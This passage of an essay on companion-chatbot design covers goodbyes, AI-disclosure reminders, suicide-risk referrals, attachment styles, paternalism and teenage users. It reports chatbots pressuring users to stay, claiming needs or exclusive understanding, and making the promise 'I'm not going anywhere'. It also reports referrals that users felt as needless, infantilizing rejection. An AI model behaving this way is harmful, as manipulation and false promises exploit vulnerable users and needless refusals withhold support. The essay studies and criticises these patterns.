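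Telling a user to "talk to someone you trust" leaves her with the hardest part, choosing the person and starting the conversation. The model could suggest someone she has already mentioned and help her with the first sentence. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest practicing such conversations through role-play that is clearly labeled as fictional.

Goodbyes should be short and warm, without a last question that gives the user a reason to stay. Some people already find it hard to leave. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a married father who uninstalled a chat app because he was constantly thinking about its imaginary world. Afterwards he felt "empty" and "broken", even though he knew the character he missed was only code. A chatbot that begged him to stay would have made leaving harder.

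A model also shouldn't claim to have needs, since users may then feel obliged to check on it every day, as Smith and colleagues warn. It shouldn't claim to understand a user better than anyone else does, because it has only what she has told it to go on and has never seen her with her friends.

Finally, a model should behave consistently and be honest about being an AI, about what it will remember and about what might change. In *Fostering Attachment Security*, people who were often in situations with clear information and shared interests became more secure with their partner over time. A chatbot's interests may be hard to judge, but its maker can at least provide clear information. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which advises on designing companions for teenagers, recommends letting users control and delete what the chatbot remembers.

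| Behaviour | Evidence from human relationships | Tested on chatbot users? |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort, then return the decision | Goal support predicted falling anxiety only alongside reassurance | No |
| Help the user approach a particular person | People with supportive spouses took on more challenges | Partly. Rehearsing with an AI made people more likely to have a hard conversation |
| Welcome departures | Interference predicted lower self-esteem | Partly. Pressure at a goodbye kept people chatting and made some feel manipulated, but nobody measured their autonomy |
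| Claim no needs or exclusive understanding | Mutual dependence seemed to raise anxiety | Partly. Relationship-seeking versions made people want the AI more, but they differed from the others in several ways at once |
| Be consistent and honest | Clear information went with growing security | Barely. An option to restore a changed companion reduced the grief that people *imagined* |

### Four difficult conversations

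The replies below are invented, and nobody has tested them.

| Situation | Reply that feeds reliance | Reply that supports autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Owen asks, for the ninth night running, whether the breakup was his fault | "No, you did nothing wrong. She'll regret it. Come back and ask me whenever you start to doubt it." | "This sounds as painful as it did last night. I don't know why she left, and my guesses only seem to help for an hour. You said Sam went through this last year. Do you want to work out how to ask him for a drink?" |
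| A user says, "You are the only one who understands me" | "I do understand you, in a way the people around you never will." | "I'm glad talking here helps. I only know what you've told me, and you explained it very clearly. Is there any of it you wish your sister knew?" |
| A user is pleased that she rang her landlord without rehearsing first | "Amazing! Next time run it past me and we'll make it even better." | "You'd been dreading that call, and you did it on your own. How did it go?" |
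| A user misses an earlier model and asks the new one to be it again | "Of course. I'm still the same underneath, and I missed you too." | "I'm a different model, so I can't be the one you miss. I can try a similar style if you'd like, but it would be an imitation. What did you value most about those conversations?" |

A chatbot can't know the answer to Owen's question, so any comfort he gets from a confident "no" is bound to wear off. The model would do better to comfort him and take his pain seriously, and refuse only to keep guessing. This depends on the model being able to see the earlier conversations. If it can't, it shouldn't pretend to remember them, but it could ask how he felt after the last time he got an answer.

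Arguing with the user who feels that only the chatbot understands her would probably make her feel less understood. The better reply credits her for explaining herself, a skill she could use with someone else. It mentions her sister in a question because the sister may be part of the problem. If the user says she doesn't wish anyone else knew, the model should accept her answer and continue the conversation.

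An assistant could easily respond badly to the call to the landlord, even though it looks like the easiest of the four. Advice on how to do better next time would be the kind of unneeded help that was associated with lower self-esteem in married couples. Extravagant praise isn't much better, because the assistant would be judging how well she did. Asking how the call went would let her judge that for herself.

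People who grieve tend to move back and forth between facing the loss and rebuilding their lives, according to a theory of bereavement that Poonsiriwong and colleagues use. The reply to the user who misses an earlier model leaves room for both. It's less clear whether the new model should offer to imitate the old one. Imitation would respect what the user asked for, but it could also keep her searching for a companion that no longer exists. It seems reasonable for the new model to offer once and say plainly that it would be an imitation, but it should stop if she keeps correcting it to get the voice exactly right.

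### Reminders that it's an AI

New York requires regular reminders that a companion chatbot isn't human, on the theory that people who remember this are less likely to become dependent. In an opinion paper described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that this theory is wrong, because people in relationships with chatbots already know the chatbot isn't human and become attached anyway.

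A persuasion experiment suggests that people can recognize an AI without a label. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 509 people talked to an unlabeled chatbot, and 98% said afterwards that it was an AI. Almost a third wrongly remembered seeing a label.

The possible harms of reminders are more speculative. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think that a lonely person could feel lonelier if a reminder that the chatbot isn't human interrupts her only source of support. They also warn that, in the most extreme cases, reminders could encourage suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its own reality. And they suggest that reminders could strengthen attachment, since people may confide in a chatbot because it can't judge or tease them.

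However, *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment with the opposite result. People told the chatbot more about themselves, and felt more supported, when they thought it was human. Both results could be true of different people. Someone who chooses to open Replika may want a listener who isn't human, while someone assigned to a chat by a researcher may prefer a person.

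Reminders might also have a downside if they work. De Freitas reports that in the three-week companion trial with 183 people, those who saw the chatbot as more humanlike said it had a larger effect on their dealings with other people. This correlation relies on self-reports, so it's a weak reason to let users forget what they are talking to.

A model should still say it's an AI when a user asks or seems not to know, because the alternative is deception. Beyond that, telling people things they don't know would probably help more. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that people were less persuaded when they learned the chatbot was trying to persuade them. By analogy, a companion app may be more useful if it tells users that it earns more when they stay longer, or that the company may change the companion next month. No one has tested whether such messages reduce emotional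 reliance. The timing also needs testing, but the middle of a crisis seems a poor moment for any automatic notice.

### When a referral feels like rejection

Some users feel that a chatbot is getting rid of them when it refuses to continue or sends them to a professional. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports interviews with users and mental health professionals. One man felt he was "losing a friend" when ChatGPT stopped discussing something with him. Another felt "infantilized" when he mentioned tiring more easily after a drink and the chatbot recommended that he see a doctor. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) describes users who felt they had to "fight with AI to get empathy".

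Anxious people should be especially sensitive to this because they expect rejection, but these studies didn't compare anxious and secure users. One professional thought that a hopeless or depressed person might conclude that even the AI didn't want to help. A referral can still be right when the user feels rejected. The man who felt he was losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him for help, and wished he had listened earlier. But he lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, while another user avoided crisis lines because she feared that the police would turn up at her door.

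For people at risk of suicide, the bigger problem may be how chatbots respond after they decline help. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. In each, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every referral, up to ten times. All the chatbots recommended outside help at first, but they varied widely in whether they kept doing so. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all ten.

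Neither pattern looks right. Chatbots that gave up sooner were much more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (the correlation between persistence and this behaviour was −.80). Claude Opus 5 told one user, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere", a promise no model can keep because companies retire models. However, Claude models kept asking about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely asked once the user had changed the subject.

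Of 8,818 chatbot replies that urged users to seek help, only 2% asked about obstacles to getting it. Suicide-prevention courses for the general public teach people to ask why someone doesn't want help, and a secure base would do the same. A model could ask what makes calling hard. If the user fears the police, it could explain what usually happens on such a call or help her contact a doctor or a friend instead. It should stay in the conversation throughout.

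The simulated users had no personal history and gave scripted refusals, and the researchers used the models without the extra safety layers that consumer apps may add. Nobody has shown that asking about obstacles makes chatbot users more likely to get help, but it seems more promising than repeating a phone number ten times or dropping the subject.

Wording could make referrals easier to accept. Users in *Beyond the Single Turn* preferred messages that blamed the system's limits rather than the person. One liked that Replika said it was "still learning" how to talk about a topic. A professional suggested acknowledging that it's normal to develop a connection after talking for so long, then saying plainly that the person needs to see someone. If the danger is immediate, the model should be direct even if that hurts the user.

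### Adapting to attachment style

Feeney and Collins cite research in which emotional support from a partner calmed securely attached people more, while dismissive (avoidant) people responded better to practical support. In principle, a model could recognise avoidant users and offer them a plan instead of sympathy. Wang and colleagues see promise in designs that borrow from therapies for insecure attachment, and want developers to treat anxious users as a vulnerable group.

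The same researchers also warn that a user who has never mentioned her love life might unknowingly reveal something about it, because attachment anxiety shows in how people write to ChatGPT. A company that can identify people who fear abandonment could comfort them more skilfully, but it could also work out which users are most easily guilted into keeping a subscription. Wang and colleagues suggest that regulators may need to limit this kind of profiling.

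Tailoring responses to a user's attachment style wouldn't work very well at present, because the signs are too faint to judge individuals by and people's patterns differ from one relationship to the next. The categories are also crude. Wang and colleagues split their participants at the middle score on each dimension, which classed only 27% of them as "secure". Even a correct label could mislead. In another study that Feeney and Collins review, avoidant people were less likely to tell their partner about a stressful event, but supportive comments calmed them *more* than they calmed secure people. A model that gave avoidant users only practical help would have withheld support that worked for them.

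A model can get most of the benefit by responding to what someone does in the conversation. If a user asks the same question three times, it can gently point this out, whatever her attachment style. If it isn't sure what kind of help she wants, it can ask whether she'd rather talk things through or get something done, which leaves the choice with her and requires no psychological profile.

### Is it paternalistic to discourage a bond?

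One woman in *Beyond the Single Turn* manages a disability and talks to ChatGPT to save her limited energy for the people she can see. She said that without it she would be "more alone and more sad", rather than have a full social calendar. She found a chatbot's suggestion to take a walk outside insulting.

Her case shows why Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, asks "Compared to what?" Nudging her towards other people assumes that they are available and that she hasn't thought of them. Hours of use also don't show how much a person relies on a model. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that similar amounts of use can reflect casual enjoyment, a little extra reassurance or something more central to how a person copes.

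Maurich Novelli and colleagues argue instead that chatbots should be tools that support human relationships, not substitutes for them, and that even people who use them mostly for practical purposes may be harmed. This is a sensible principle for designing products, but as a rule for individual conversations it would require a model to discourage the disabled woman from something she has good reason to value.

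Some of this disagreement disappears if we separate what a model does from what it tells the user to do. A model can refrain from guilt-tripping a user or saying that it loves her without being paternalistic, because she loses nothing she was entitled to and can still talk for as long as she likes. Repeatedly telling a competent adult to see her friends after she has said she is content is paternalistic, and needs a better justification, such as immediate danger or her own earlier request for help cutting down her use.

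The hard case is a user who is content because of the bond. Suppose a man wanted in March to rejoin his choir, but by September, after six months of talking to an assistant every evening, he no longer cares. If AI support shifts people's preferences, his satisfaction in September isn't much evidence that the bond is good for him. But people also lose interest in choirs for ordinary reasons, and we don't usually think our friends should hold us to everything we wanted six months ago.

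If he has agreed to let the model remember such things, a reasonable compromise is for it to mention the choir once and ask whether he still wants to go back. If he says no, it should accept that. It might be even better for the model to explain its limits before people come to rely on it, as both users and professionals in *Beyond the Single Turn* wanted chatbots to do. One professional compared this explanation to a medicine label and wanted it to include signs that the chatbot had stopped helping. An adult who knows these signs can watch for them, so the model has less reason to interrupt.

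### What should differ for teenagers

The objection to paternalism is much weaker when the user is 14. Adults already make many decisions for teenagers, and more may be at stake in a teenager's bond with a chatbot. Davis and Granqvist write that attachment patterns can change at any age but that change may become slower and harder as people get older. Teenagers are also learning to rely on friends and partners instead of mainly on their parents, and they need practice at it. A chatbot that is always patient gives them little practice at being turned down or making up after an argument.

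*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* recommends that AI companions for teenagers never express jealousy, neediness or distress when a user leaves, and never use emotional replies to prolong a conversation. Adults would benefit from the same rules, but it makes sense to go further for teenagers. A model should refuse romantic roleplay even if they ask for it, bring up other people sooner, and involve an adult more readily when there is danger. A parent is usually a sensible suggestion, but sometimes the parent is the problem, so the model should ask which adult the teenager would find easiest to talk to.

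Chatbots should still comfort teenagers. If a girl says her friends left her out at lunch and the chatbot answers with a helpline number, she may well stop confiding in it, and perhaps in anyone else. It would do better to say that being left out hurts, ask what happened, and then ask whether one of those friends might be easier to talk to. If she wants to try, it can help her decide what to say to that friend tomorrow.
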